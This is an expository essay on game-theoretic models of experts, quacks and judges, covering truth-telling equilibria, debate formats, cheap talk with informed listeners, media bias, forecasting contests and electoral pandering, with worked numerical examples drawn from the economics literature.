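When speaker 1 says 0.5, the judge compares the possibility that he is an expert who saw 0.5 with the possibility that he is a quack who chose to say it. She rejects him only in situations where a quack is at least as likely as an expert. So the situations in which switching to 0.6 would turn rejection into acceptance arise at least as often for a quack who says 0.5 as for an expert who saw 0.5. She accepts him only where an expert is at least as likely, so the situations in which switching would turn acceptance into rejection arise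 at least as often for the expert as for the quack. Switching from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore helps the expert no more than it would help the quack.

The quack, however, has already chosen to say 0.5. At a saddle point he sends only messages that serve him at least as well as any other, given what he knows, so the switch would gain him nothing. It follows that the expert gains nothing from it either. If a and b measure how often the expert and the quack say 0.5, the whole argument fits on a line:

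a × (expert's gain from the lie) ≤ b × (quack's average gain from the same lie) ≤ 0.

The average is over the different signals that might have led the quack to say 0.5. If the quack never says 0.5, b is zero. The judge then knows that anyone who says 0.5 is the expert and always picks him, so the expert cannot improve his chances by lying.

In the two-valued example, an expert who reports the opposite of his signal cuts his chance of being picked from 57.2% to 33.2%, a loss of 24 percentage points. The same lie cuts the quack's chance from 42.8% to 33.2%, a loss of 9.6 points.

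This argument holds whatever the shape of the noise and however the judge breaks ties. It explains why her preference for extreme claims does not corrupt the expert. She can give extreme messages any bonus, as long as the quack does not want to move towards them from the messages he already sends. The adviser in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models of reputation lacks this protection, because his reward follows directly from the evaluator's beliefs and the evaluator has no selection rule to adjust.

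### Where the theorem stops

Two advisers who have studied a question separately may each know something the other doesn't, so one's signal is not a garbled copy of the other's. Suppose that in the two-valued example the quack's signal is right 70% of the time and, given the state, is independent of the expert's. The judge's signal then matches the expert's about 77% of the time when the quack's signal agrees with the expert's, and about 68% when it disagrees. With a garbled copy, the figure was 74% in both cases. The proof of Theorem 2 treats the judge's signal as depending on the expert's signal alone, so it does not cover independent signals. In this example the expert still does better by telling the truth, winning 56% of the time compared with 32% if he reports the opposite, but the theorem does not guarantee honesty in general.

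A more serious difficulty arises if both speakers may be experts. Under one of Hörner and Onuchic's selection rules, when both messages are consistent with the judge's signal, the judge is more likely to pick the more extreme one the more extreme it is. At e = 0.3, he picks a message of 0.9 over a milder consistent one 86% of the time. Suppose the judge kept this rule when each speaker might independently be an expert or a quack. An expert who sees 0.9 and reports it ties with another honest expert who does the same, so he wins half the time. If he says 0.91 instead, his message still fits the judge's signal 98% of the time, and he wins about 85% of the time. Against a quack, the exaggeration lowers his chance of winning by less than two percentage points. He therefore gains by exaggerating if he sees even a 5% chance that the other speaker is also an expert.

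The temptation comes from the jump in the rule when two messages coincide. With exactly one expert, two consistent messages coincide with probability zero, so the jump does no harm. A smoother rule might remove the temptation while still keeping the quack from moving toward moderate messages, but Hörner and Onuchic leave finding one as an open problem.

They also leave open what happens with more than two speakers. Competition among several quacks might push them all to more radical claims, or it might weaken each one's reason to imitate any particular message. The proof doesn't obviously extend to this case. With two quacks and one expert, a quack can lose because the judge picked the other quack, so his losing no longer means that she gains.

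### Why no other format helps

Proposition 7 of the November revision shows that no equilibrium of any communication format gives the judge a better chance of finding the expert than the honest equilibrium of the simple game. She gains nothing by holding several rounds, interviewing the speakers privately, or asking each about the other. The result holds even if she can promise in advance to use their answers in a way that she would later regret.

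The proof uses a standard device, the *revelation principle*. The judge could reproduce the outcome of any procedure by asking each speaker in private for his role and his information, and promising the result that the original procedure would have given for speakers with those roles and that information. So it is enough to consider procedures of this kind in which both speakers answer truthfully.

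When both speakers claim to be the expert, such a procedure must pick one of them based on their reported signals and the judge's own. This is a selection rule, and the quack can trigger it by claiming to be the expert and reporting any signal he likes. By the definition of the value, he can then get himself picked with probability at least v, averaged over which speaker he is. He will admit to being the quack only if admitting it gets him picked at least as often. The judge is wrong whenever she picks him, so she errs with probability at least v under every procedure, which is exactly how often she errs in the honest equilibrium.

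At e = 0.2, for example, she could promise to pick a confessed quack 9.3% of the time. He would then be willing to confess, and she would know for certain who the expert was. But keeping her promise would mean deliberately picking the wrong man that often, and she would do no better than if nobody had confessed.

The result is about what a judge can achieve. It doesn't imply that all formats are equally good, since a bad one can still leave her worse off.

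### Refusals and payments

The quack's guarantee depends on the judge having to choose someone. If she refuses both speakers, she and the quack both lose, so the game between them is no longer zero-sum. A threat to refuse whenever both speakers claim to be the expert would therefore stop him from lying.

The threat works only if the judge can commit to it. If both speakers claim to be the expert, she would be right half the time by picking at random and never by refusing to pick, so she would want to break her word. The threat also depends on her knowing that exactly one speaker is the expert. If the speakers' types were independent, both claims might be true, and two claims would not prove that anyone had lied.

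Payments would also change the result. In the economists' version of King Solomon's dilemma, both women know which of them is the mother, and the child is worth more to her than to the impostor, say 10 against 6. The king asks the first woman whether she is the mother. If she says no, the second woman gets the child. If she says yes, the second woman may either accept this or buy the child for 8, in which case the first woman pays a small fine. Only the mother would pay 8. An impostor who speaks first therefore expects to be challenged and fined, so she says no. The mother always gets the child, and nobody pays anything.

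Glazer and Ma introduced this kind of scheme. *Distributing Awards Efficiently* showed that their version has inefficient equilibria when there are more than two claimants, and modified it to remove them. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, found a mechanism that works for many claimants, provided everyone knows that the person who values the object most knows that he does.

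In Hörner and Onuchic's game, a fine that depended on the judge's signal would separate the expert from the quack. A price alone would not, because being picked is worth the same to both. Suppose the judge fines anyone who claims to be the expert and then sends a message inconsistent with her signal. The expert never pays, because his message is always consistent. At e = 0.2, the quack's message is consistent at most 20% of the time. If the fine is slightly more than a quarter of what being picked is worth, he expects to lose by claiming expertise, so he admits that he has none.

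### Speaking in turn

Panels and courts usually hear people one after another. Hörner and Onuchic study this as "polite talk". The judge chooses at random who speaks first. The second speaker hears the first and then replies, and the judge picks one of them at the end. The other rules are the same as in the main model, with e below 1/4.

A quack who speaks second has heard the truth from the expert. He can repeat it, or say something close enough to have a good chance of being consistent with the judge's signal. The judge knows this, so a plausible second message is weak evidence of expertise. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic describe, she picks the first speaker if his message is consistent with her signal and the second speaker otherwise.

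Given this rule, a quack who speaks first wants only to be consistent. He picks at random from the messages between -(1 - 2e) and 1 - 2e, each of which is consistent with probability e. A quack who speaks second knows he will lose, so it doesn't matter what he says. Hörner and Onuchic let him choose evenly among the messages within 2e of the truth, the only ones that could be consistent. The expert tells the truth in either position.

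The judge's rule has to make sense given these plans. At e = 0.2, a quack who speaks first spreads his messages over a range of width 1.2, and one who speaks second usually spreads his over a range of width 0.8. If she hears two consistent messages, neither close to the ends of the scale, the second is more likely than the first to have come from a quack, by a ratio of 1.2 to 0.8, so she is 60% sure that the first speaker is the expert. At e = 1/4 the two ranges have the same width, and this reason to prefer the first speaker disappears.

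The quack wins if he speaks first, which happens half the time, and is consistent, which happens with probability e. The judge is therefore right with probability

1 - e/2,

compared with 1 - e/2 + e²/6 when the speakers report simultaneously. At e = 0.2, the figures are 0.900 and 0.907. Because the truth-telling game is zero-sum here too, every sequential equilibrium with an honest expert gives the same 0.900. The January draft gives the quack's payoffs as e and e - e²/3, which is twice the probability that he wins in each case, but the comparison comes out the same way.

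The small difference arises because the judge can discourage moderate messages when reports are simultaneous but not when they are sequential. With simultaneous reports, a consistent quack wins half the time on average. The judge's preference for extreme claims gives him no reason to keep to the middle, so his messages cover the whole range and are consistent with probability e - e²/3. With sequential reports, the judge accepts every consistent message from the first speaker, so a quack who speaks first can stay in the middle and be consistent with probability e. He never wins when he speaks second, so averaged over the two positions he wins with probability e/2, slightly more than the (e - e²/3)/2 he gets when reports are simultaneous.

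If the judge must hear the speakers in turn and trusts one of them slightly more, she should let that one speak first. Suppose e is 0.2 and she thinks the more trusted speaker is the expert with probability 55%. She then errs only when he is the quack and happens to be consistent, which has probability 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, so she is right 91% of the time. If the less trusted speaker went first, she would be right 89% of the time.

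### Debates with other aims

Older work on debate often finds that the order of speaking matters a good deal and that speaking in turn can be better. These findings do not conflict with Proposition 7, because the judges in that work have a different goal from the judge in this paper.

In *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001), the decision maker wants to make the right decision and already knows how reliable each expert is. Each expert speaks once, in public, and wants to look well informed once the truth is known. As in the other reputational models, an expert reveals his signal only when opinion is still balanced enough for the signal to change his mind.

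The Talmud has junior judges speak first in capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. If the most senior judge began, a junior who disagreed would not dare to say so. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this rule can fail. In their example, the state is high or low with equal odds, and four experts have signals that are right with probability 5/8, 9/14, 25/34 and 5/6. Each signal multiplies the odds of the state it indicates, by 5/3, 9/5, 25/9 and 5 respectively. Suppose the three weaker experts saw "high" and the best one saw "low". Together the four signals favor high by five to three.

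If they speak in order of rank, weakest first, the two weakest say "high" and move the odds to three to one for high. The third expert's signal could shift the odds by a factor of only about 2.8, so he would say "high" whatever he had seen, and nobody learns anything from him. The best expert then says "low", which moves the odds to five to three for low, and the decision maker gets it wrong. If the best expert speaks third instead, opinion is then balanced enough for the remaining expert to be believed, and his report of "high" brings the odds back to five to three for high.

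With five experts of nearly equal ability, every speaking order may lose some of their information. Once the first two agree, the other three copy them, even if all three saw evidence for the opposite conclusion. Replacing a committee member with a better-informed one can also make the decision worse, because the others copy the stronger early opinion instead of reporting what they saw.

Simultaneous reports avoid the copying, and in this model they reveal all the experts' signals if the prior is even, but they can fail to do so if it is uneven. Suppose the high state has a prior probability of 70%, and two experts are right 65% and 80% of the time. The weaker expert is not credible at that prior, so his signal is lost if both report at once. If the stronger expert speaks first and says "low", the probability of high falls to about 37%, and the weaker expert becomes credible. If the weaker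 expert then says "high", the probability rises to about 52% and the decision changes. Speaking in turn therefore reveals the weaker expert's signal when it can affect the decision, since it would not have mattered if the stronger expert had said "high".

Here the first report helps by changing what the next expert is willing to reveal. In Hörner and Onuchic's honest equilibrium, the expert already reveals everything he knows, so only the quack can use the first report.

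*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate between two people who both know all the facts and cannot lie. Each of five facts favors one side or the other, and the listener wants to rule for the side that has at least three. Each debater wants to win whichever side the facts favor, and can present only facts that favor him. The listener has time for only two facts in total, and chooses the debate rules that minimize the number of mistakes across the 32 possible combinations of facts.

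If one debater presents two facts, the best rule makes four mistakes. He wins if he shows any two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, so he wins wrongly when he has one of these pairs and no other facts. If each debater presents one fact at the same time, the best rule makes five mistakes. If one debater presents a fact and the other then answers it, the best rule makes three.

The sequential rule specifies which facts count as answers to which others. In Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, only fact 2 answers fact 1. If the first debater presents fact 1 and his opponent does not reply with fact 2, the listener can infer that fact 2 also favors the first debater, so she learns about two facts from one exchange. Some of the rule's consequences look unfair. Facts 1 and 3 do not answer each other, so if one debater presents fact 1 and the other presents fact 3, whoever spoke first wins. Glazer and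 Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has such a feature, even though all five facts carry equal weight.

The inference from silence works because a debater who lacks a fact cannot pretend to have it. If debaters could make claims that their opponents could disprove, the listener could avoid all mistakes. She would ask the first debater to name three facts in his favor and rule against him only if his opponent proved that one of them did not favor him. Hörner and Onuchic's speakers cannot prove or disprove anything, so a quack who hears the truth from the expert can repeat it word for word. The judge's only independent check is still her own signal.

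## What the judge learns, and whether better-informed judges gain more

In the honest equilibrium of the main model, the expert reports the true state, so a judge who recognises him also learns the fact in dispute. Her signal allows a range of states, and the two messages narrow it to one or two values. If only one message is consistent with her signal, she knows it is true. If both are, she knows one is true and thinks each equally likely.

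Suppose e is 0.3, the expert truthfully says 0.2 and the quack says 0.5. A judge whose signal is 0 knows that the state is at most 0.3, so she becomes certain that it is 0.2. A judge whose signal is 0.35 can rule out neither message and considers them equally likely. No judge can become certain of 0.5, because the true state is always consistent with her signal. Judges who hear the same two messages can therefore differ in how certain they are, but they never become certain of different states.

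### Two ways to measure learning

The judge learns the state for certain unless the quack's message happens to be consistent with her signal, which has probability e - e²/3. In Proposition 2, Hörner and Onuchic therefore put her chance of certainty at

1 - e + e²/3.

This is 73% at e = 0.3 and 52% at e = 0.6. Before the speakers talked, neither judge had any chance of knowing the exact value, so the better-informed one gains more certain knowledge from the same conversation. Hörner and Onuchic describe this as information begetting information. (Their January draft gave the probability as 1 - e²/3, or 97% at e = 0.3. That cannot be right, since the judge finds the expert only 86.5% of the time.)

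Certainty is a crude measure, because a judge who has narrowed a wide range down to two values has also learned something. Proposition 3 uses the variance of her beliefs, which is the average squared distance between the state and her best estimate of it. A judge with a signal near the middle of the scale starts with a range of width 2e and a variance of e²/3. With probability e the quack's message falls in that range too. She is then left with two values whose average variance is e²/6, so her expected variance after the messages is e³/6. Signals near the ends of the scale change these figures a little. Averaged over all signals, the messages reduce expected variance by

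e²/3 - e³/3 + e⁴/10,

which grows with e.

| Noise bound e | Chance of certainty | Expected variance before the messages | Expected variance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.093 |

By this measure the worse-informed judge gains more, mainly because she starts with more uncertainty. The difference in variance between the judges at 0.3 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.059 to 0.019. But the better-informed judge gains more in proportion. The messages remove 86% of her variance and only 73% of the other judge's, so the worse-informed judge's variance goes from about three times hers to about six times.

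Which measure matters depends on what the judge needs to know. A judge who must file a document by a deadline needs the exact date, so two candidate dates may help her little more than a range would. For a judge budgeting for next year's fuel prices, two nearby figures may be nearly as useful as one.

### Extreme truths

Judges learn extreme states more often than moderate ones. At e = 0.3, the judge has a 70% chance of learning the state with certainty if it lies between -0.4 and 0.4, and an 85% chance if it is at either end of the scale. If the state is 1, for example, the judge's signal may be 1.1, which leaves only the values from 0.8 to 1 possible. The quack's message, which could be anywhere on the scale, falls in that range 10% of the time. A signal of 0 leaves a range three times as wide, so the quack's message falls in it 30% of the time.

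The edges matter more to a judge with a poor signal because her range runs past them more often. At e = 0.6, she has a 42% chance of learning the state for certain when it is 0 and a 70% chance when it is 1. She learns the state less often than the better-informed judge wherever it lies, but the states she does learn are more often extreme. States beyond 0.8 in either direction make up 20% of all states, 22% of those a judge with e = 0.3 learns for certain, and 25% of those a judge with e = 0.6 learns for certain.

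### Finding the expert and guessing the state

Suppose the judge must name the exact state instead of picking a speaker. In the honest equilibrium she can repeat the message of whichever speaker she would have picked, and she is right exactly when he is the expert. Her chance of success is the same in both tasks:

1 - e/2 + e²/6.

At e = 0.3 this is 86.5%, which is the 73% of cases in which she is certain plus half of the remaining 27%.

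Proposition 4 shows that no other equilibrium gives the judge a better chance of naming the state than the honest one. The state can take any value in a continuous range, so a guess based on her signal alone has no chance of being exactly right, and she needs a message that points to particular values. In any equilibrium, however she guesses, she can pick the speaker whose message, if he were the expert, would point to the value she guesses. A quack doesn't know the state, so the chance that his message points to the true value is zero. Whenever her guess is right, she has therefore also picked the expert. She cannot guess correctly more often than she can find the expert, and she finds him most often in the honest equilibrium.

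The reverse doesn't hold. In the equilibrium where the speakers say only "plus" or "minus", a judge with e = 0.3 finds the expert 71% of the time and never learns the exact state.

A judge who wants to be close rather than exactly right should guess differently. If only 0.2 and 0.5 remain and they are equally likely, her best guess is 0.35, even though it is certainly wrong. Her squared error is then 0.0225, compared with an average of 0.045 if she guesses either value.

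### When knowing more means hearing less

A listener can be worse off for knowing more when her adviser wants to influence her action. Her knowledge can make his advice less informative, and she may lose more from this than she gains from what she knows.

Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1. The listener wants her action to equal the state, the adviser wants it to be 1/3 higher, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between her action and the one they want. If the listener has no signal, the adviser can credibly tell her whether the state is 0. When the state is 0, telling the truth leads her to choose 0, which is 1/3 below the action he wants. Lying leads her to choose 3/4, which is 5/12 above it, so he prefers to tell the truth.

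Now suppose the listener has a signal that is right 70% of the time and never confuses 0 with 1. If the state is 0 and the adviser denies it, she will usually see a signal of 0, conclude that the state must be 1/2, and choose 1/2. If she sees a signal of 1/2 instead, she chooses 0.65. Both actions are closer than 0 to the 1/3 he wants, so he lies, and his messages become worthless. Her expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071, so she would do better if she could commit to ignoring the signal.

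The listener's knowledge pulls her action back towards the truth, so the adviser loses less by exaggerating. It also makes her reaction harder to predict, which may lead a risk-averse adviser to be more precise. With squared losses, the first effect is stronger. Moreno de Barreda proves that for any bias, a precise enough signal ends communication. With evenly spread noise of the kind Hörner and Onuchic use, every improvement in the listener's signal reduces what the adviser tells her. If the state lies between 0 and 1 and the bias is 1/20, a listener with a noise bound between about 0.30 and 0.34 does worse than one with no signal. But in one numerical case, an extremely risk-averse adviser conveys information only if the listener has a signal.

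Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, found the same problem when the listener has only two actions. Suppose the state is high or low with equal odds. The listener and the adviser each get 1 if her action matches the state. She also gets 0.1 if she takes the high action, and he gets 0.1 if she takes the low one. His signal is right 80% of the time. If she has no signal of her own, he reports his honestly, because persuading her to take the low action after he sees a high signal would make her wrong too often to be worth the bonus.

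Suppose the judge's own signal is right 78% of the time. The adviser's report then changes her action only when she has seen "low". If he has seen "high", the two signals nearly cancel out in that case, and the high state is only 53% likely. The high action is worth 0.53 to him, and the low action is worth 0.47 plus his bonus of 0.10, or 0.57, so he says "low". She can therefore no longer believe him and has to rely on her own signal, which makes her right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for an uninformed listener who could follow his advice.

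The effect of the listener's knowledge depends on what kind it is. In *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012), the listener's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and she cannot tell which. When the adviser's message contradicts her signal, she concludes that it was noise and ignores it. Her signal therefore does not reduce the effect of a lie, and the adviser can be more informative than he would be with an uninformed listener. With a bias of 1/4, he can convey something if her signal has any chance of being right, but nothing if she has no signal.

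In Hörner and Onuchic's honest equilibrium, the expert tells the judge everything he knows, however good her signal is. He has no preferred action to steer her towards by lying, and a better signal is more likely to expose a false report. In the main model, the quack's behaviour doesn't depend on the quality of her signal either. He spreads his messages evenly over the scale at every noise bound.

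Extra knowledge also cannot hurt the judge here for a more general reason. Once the expert is honest, the judge and the quack are playing a zero-sum game. If the judge gets an additional signal, she can ignore it and keep her old selection rule, which limits the quack to the same chance of success as before, whatever he believes she will do. The listener facing a biased adviser could also resolve to ignore her signal, but the adviser would not believe her, because she would want to use it once he had spoken. The argument for the judge depends on the speakers caring only about being picked. A consultant who also wanted the client to buy a particular product would have a reason to slant his advice, and the client's knowledge might then make him less honest.

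### Unequal news audiences

Hörner and Onuchic apply these results to competing news outlets, with two outlets as the speakers and each reader as a judge. According to the January draft, the equilibrium extends to a population of readers with different noise bounds if the outlets want as many readers as possible. Neither outlet has to tailor its report. Whatever kind of reader it faces, the informed outlet does best to be honest, and the uninformed one can do no better than spread its messages evenly over the scale. Over many stories, readers with a noise bound of 0.3 will learn the exact truth 73% of the time and readers with a bound of 0.6 only 52%, even though they all see the same reports.

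Other theories explain unequal knowledge by differences in the reports people receive. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), a high-quality news outlet always knows the truth and reports it, while an ordinary outlet has an imperfect signal and wants readers to think it is high-quality. Rational readers take surprising reports as a sign of poor quality, so the ordinary outlet slants its news towards what they already believe.

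Suppose an audience thinks the high state is 70% likely, and an ordinary outlet's signal is right 80% of the time. A high-quality outlet will report "high" 70% of the time, while an honest ordinary outlet would do so only 62% of the time. If the audience never learns the truth, the ordinary outlet matches the 70% rate by reporting "high" after about 21% of its low signals. Like the quack, it imitates how often a better source gives each report, but unlike the quack, it has real information and suppresses some of it. When the state is low, its report is right only 63% of the time, rather than the 80% it would achieve by reporting its signal honestly. An audience that thinks the low state is more likely can have its own outlet, which slants toward "low".

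The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth elsewhere, and above a certain probability the outlet reports honestly. Readers with good independent information therefore get better reports. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the reports stay the same, but those readers are better at judging them. Competition can also reduce slant, because a rival may expose a false report. Gentzkow and Shapiro add that competition can fail to do this if one company owns all the outlets.

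Competition has a less welcome effect in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022). The outlets have no partisan aims and report without distortion, but their resources are limited, so they must choose which aspects of a policy to cover. A health bill, for instance, might improve the quality of care, which everyone wants, and increase redistribution, which some want and others oppose. A single outlet does well by covering what interests everyone. As more outlets enter, each covers relatively more of what matters to a particular group.

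A small example based on their set-up shows why this increases disagreement. Two readers both want better care, but each puts somewhat more weight on redistribution, which one supports and the other opposes. If both read an outlet that covers only the quality of care, each votes in line with her own interests about 64% of the time, and the two vote the same way two thirds of the time. If each reads an outlet that weights the two issues as she does, she votes in her own interests 75% of the time, but the two vote the same way only about 46% of the time. Each reader benefits from her own better information but is harmed by her opponent's. Perego and Yuksel prove that in a large enough society this harm outweighs the benefit for everyone, even counting the lower prices that competition brings.

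In the more recent model of *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025), outlets make their reporting less informative so that they are less interchangeable and don't have to compete so hard on price. Audiences end up fragmented and ignorant even though they start with no biases.

These mechanisms could all operate at once, but they have different policy implications. Showing everyone the same reports would remove the differences that come from catering and specialisation, but not the gap in Hörner and Onuchic's model, where everyone already sees the same reports. To narrow that gap, readers would need more background knowledge. Hörner and Onuchic cite survey evidence that fits their account. The economists Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat found that socioeconomic background affected people's ability to recognise true news far more than partisanship did.

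A sharper test would compare people who have seen the same reports but differ in background knowledge. Hörner and Onuchic predict that those who know less will identify fewer true stories, but that a larger share of the stories they identify will be unusual. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests a smaller share for readers with little independent information, because their outlets report surprising truths less reliably. The effect Hörner and Onuchic predict may be hard to detect, however. Doubling the noise bound from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the most extreme fifth of states from 22% to only 25% of the states learned, so a survey would need many stories. It would also need an agreed way to rank how implausible each story seemed beforehand.

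## Other contests between advisers: forecasters, candidates and rival experts

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the speakers only want the judge to pick them, and the judge only wants to find the expert. In other contests, a forecaster may want to win a prize, a politician to win an election, and a lobbyist to change a decision. Each of these aims can lead a well-informed person to exaggerate, or to say nothing useful, when the expert in the model would tell the truth.

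### A prize for the closest forecast

The *Wall Street Journal* runs a forecasting contest for economists twice a year and typically rewards the most accurate forecaster with an article. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out what a forecaster should say to win such a contest.

In their model, everyone starts with the same bell-shaped belief about the state, with average μ and precision ν. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals the state plus bell-shaped noise of precision τ. His honest forecast is his best estimate of the state,

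(τ·s + ν·μ)/(τ + ν).

The forecasters submit their numbers simultaneously, and the closest one wins a prize proportional to the number of entrants. When there are very many entrants, a forecaster has to be exactly right to win, and he shares the prize with everyone else who is. His expected payoff from a forecast c is therefore

q(c)/g(c),

where q(c) is the probability density he gives to the state being c, and g(c) is the density of rival forecasts at c if the state really is c.

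The forecaster in the earlier example has a signal of 6% when everyone expects growth of 2%, and his best estimate is 4%. Suppose the common belief and the signal each have a standard deviation of two points, and his rivals are honest. If he says 6% instead of 4%, he is only 37% as likely to be right. But if he is right, he shares the prize with only 22% as many rivals, because few of them will forecast 6% even when growth turns out to be 6%. His expected prize is therefore 65% higher. Some exaggeration raises his expected prize whenever his signal differs from the common expectation. A slight exaggeration barely lowers his chance of being right, because his bell curve is flat at its peak, but it immediately reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize.

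Once everyone exaggerates, the forecasts are more spread out and there is less to gain from standing apart. In equilibrium each forecaster reports μ + C·(s - μ), where

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) - τ)/(2ν).

This weight on private information is always larger than the honest weight, τ/(τ + ν). In the example it is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so the forecaster says about 4.5%. The exaggeration disappears if the forecasters have no common expectation, and it shrinks to zero as their signals become perfect. If they have no private information, their forecasts have the same distribution as the common belief. The quack in the judge's game also gives his messages the same distribution as the state, but he does so to imitate an expert, while the forecasters do so to avoid each other's forecasts.

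A reader who understands the contest loses no information from the exaggeration, because she can work back from 4.5% to a signal of 6%, and then to the best estimate of 4%. She could not do this with the vague messages that advisers send in equilibrium under a belief-based reward. A client who wanted honest forecasts could also commit to paying each forecaster according to the size of his own error, because an honest forecast minimises his expected error.

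The judge favours extreme claims too, yet her expert does not exaggerate. Suppose the noise bound is 0.3, the state is 0.9, and she uses the rule that gives a more extreme message a better chance of winning when both are consistent. The expert wins 93.9% of the time by telling the truth. If he says 1 instead, he wins 90% of the cases in which both messages are consistent, more than he would with 0.9. But his message is inconsistent one time in six, and he then loses to any consistent message from the quack. Even if the judge always picked him when neither message was consistent, he would win only 93.5% of the time.

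The judge can set her preference for extreme claims so that neither speaker gains by exaggerating. Nobody makes this adjustment in the forecasting contest, where the forecast closest to the outcome wins and the reward for differing from rivals depends on what they forecast.

Real forecasters probably want both to win contests and to have a good reputation. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives. Concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards what everyone expects, so the forecaster in the example moves from 4.5% towards 2% as that concern grows. He is honest at only one ratio of reputational to contest incentives. At twice that ratio he says about 3.5%, and at four times that ratio his forecast no longer depends on his signal. Beyond this point, no equilibrium reveals his exact signal.

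The two motives produce different patterns in the data. An honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, while a contest forecast tends to be too high when it is high and too low when it is low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies that found the contest pattern. Marinovic and colleagues describe the evidence on financial analysts as mixed, because one study of stock recommendations found that markets react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if analysts usually herd. Such tests can show which motive is stronger, but a forecaster whose motives cancel out would look the same as one who had neither.

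### Candidates who know more than voters

A candidate for office often knows more than voters about what a policy would do. Suppose there are two policies, one better in the high state and the other better in the low state. Two candidates know the state, care only about winning, and must carry out whatever they propose. The voter thinks the high state is 70% likely. If both candidates always propose the better policy, they always agree, and each wins half the time.

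Suppose the state is low and one candidate proposes the high-state policy anyway. The voter did not expect the candidates to disagree, so Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe. If she falls back on her prior and has no information of her own, she elects the candidate who pandered to it. If she instead has a signal that is right 80% of the time, she will usually see "low". That reduces the probability of the high state to 37%, so she elects the honest candidate. Pandering then wins only 20% of the time, so both candidates prefer to be honest. A signal that is right 60% of the time would not deter pandering, because the high state would still be 61% likely after a "low" signal.

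Laslier and Van der Straeten (2004), in *Electoral competition under imperfect information*, studied two parties that choose between two policies with imperfect information about which is better. They predict that both parties use their information faithfully to seek the best policy for the voter. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2025) explain in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* that this honesty depends on the voter having precise enough information of her own. Without it, the same kind of model can produce pandering. Jensen (2007), in *Elections, Private Information, and State-Dependent Candidate Quality*, similarly found that if the electorate is well enough informed, an equilibrium can exist in which candidates reveal what they know through their positions.

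Gratton (2014), in *Pandering and electoral competition*, looked for conditions under which perfectly informed candidates always propose the best policy to voters who may know arbitrarily little. Even a very weak signal could be enough. Suppose, for example, that when the candidates disagree, the voter stops trusting her prior, considers both states equally likely, and votes according to her signal. If the signal is right 51% of the time, a candidate who departs from the truth wins 49% of the time, slightly less than the half he gets by being honest. As in the judge's game, a little private information can keep informed people honest when the chooser would otherwise be undecided.

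In the election that Kartik and colleagues study, by contrast, the voter knows nothing about the state beyond the common prior. Each candidate has his own noisy signal of the best policy and commits to a platform, which can be any number. The voter sees both platforms, estimates the best policy, and elects the candidate whose platform is closer to that estimate.

Suppose the prior average is 0, the prior and the signals are equally precise, and the candidates' signals are 6 and 3. Their honest platforms would be 3 and 1.5, because each candidate discounts his own signal by half. The voter can infer both signals from these platforms, and since two signals deserve more weight than one, her best estimate is 3, the same as the first candidate's platform. She elects the candidate with the more extreme platform, as she would for almost any pair of signals, so each candidate wants to exaggerate.

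In one equilibrium, each candidate multiplies his signal by 2/3 instead of 1/2. The platforms are then 4 and 2, and the voter's estimate is still 3, so she is indifferent between them. She is indifferent whatever the signals are, so each candidate wins half the time and has no reason to change his platform. The voter learns both signals exactly and knows that the best policy is 3, but she can only choose between 4 and 2. Her average squared error is 56% of the prior variance, compared with 50% if she always elected one honest candidate and 33% if she could set the policy herself using both signals.

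Kartik and colleagues prove that in elections of this kind the voter never does better than she would by making the best use of one candidate's information. In equilibrium, a candidate must win equally often with every platform he uses, or he would drop the worse ones. Under a technical condition, which requires each candidate's signal to be informative enough about his rival's, his platforms must all do equally well against each platform the rival uses, not just on average. The voter's choice then cannot depend on what the candidates propose, so she might as well always elect the same one.

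In this election, a platform's chance of winning depends only on the two platforms. A judge with a private signal avoids this problem, because a message is more likely to win her over when it is true.

The candidates' exaggeration hurts the voter, and she would benefit from a little pandering. Among honest candidates, the winner usually has the more extreme signal, and extreme signals tend to contain large errors, so a somewhat more moderate platform would be better for her. However, moderation can also leave voters worse off. In *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections*, candidates who care enough about winning choose centrist platforms, even when polarised platforms would give voters a better pair of policies to choose from.

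### When campaign promises bind nobody

Most campaign statements are closer to cheap talk than to commitments. In *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2017) asked whether voters could learn anything from such statements. In their model, the winner learns the state after the election and then chooses a policy. A politician may or may not share the voter's policy preferences, and the voter does not know which. Once in office, he also wants to appear to share them, because that helps his later career.

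An officeholder whose views are uncertain may choose bad policies to look as if he agrees with the voter. If he cares enough about his reputation, she would rather have a politician who openly disagrees with her and has no such reputation to protect. Candidates therefore need not all claim to agree with her, which would make the claim worthless. Kartik and Van Weelden describe this as preferring a known devil to an unknown angel. They suggest that Richard Nixon, a known anti-communist, may have served voters better on relations with China than a more moderate president afraid of looking soft on communism would have.

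This preference allows campaign talk to be informative. Suppose 40% of candidates agree with the voter, and she is indifferent between a candidate who admits disagreeing with her and one she thinks is 60% likely to agree. In equilibrium, every candidate who agrees with her says so, and 44% of those who disagree also claim to agree. A candidate who claims to agree is then telling the truth 60% of the time. The remaining 56% of those who disagree admit it, and they can still win because the voter is indifferent.

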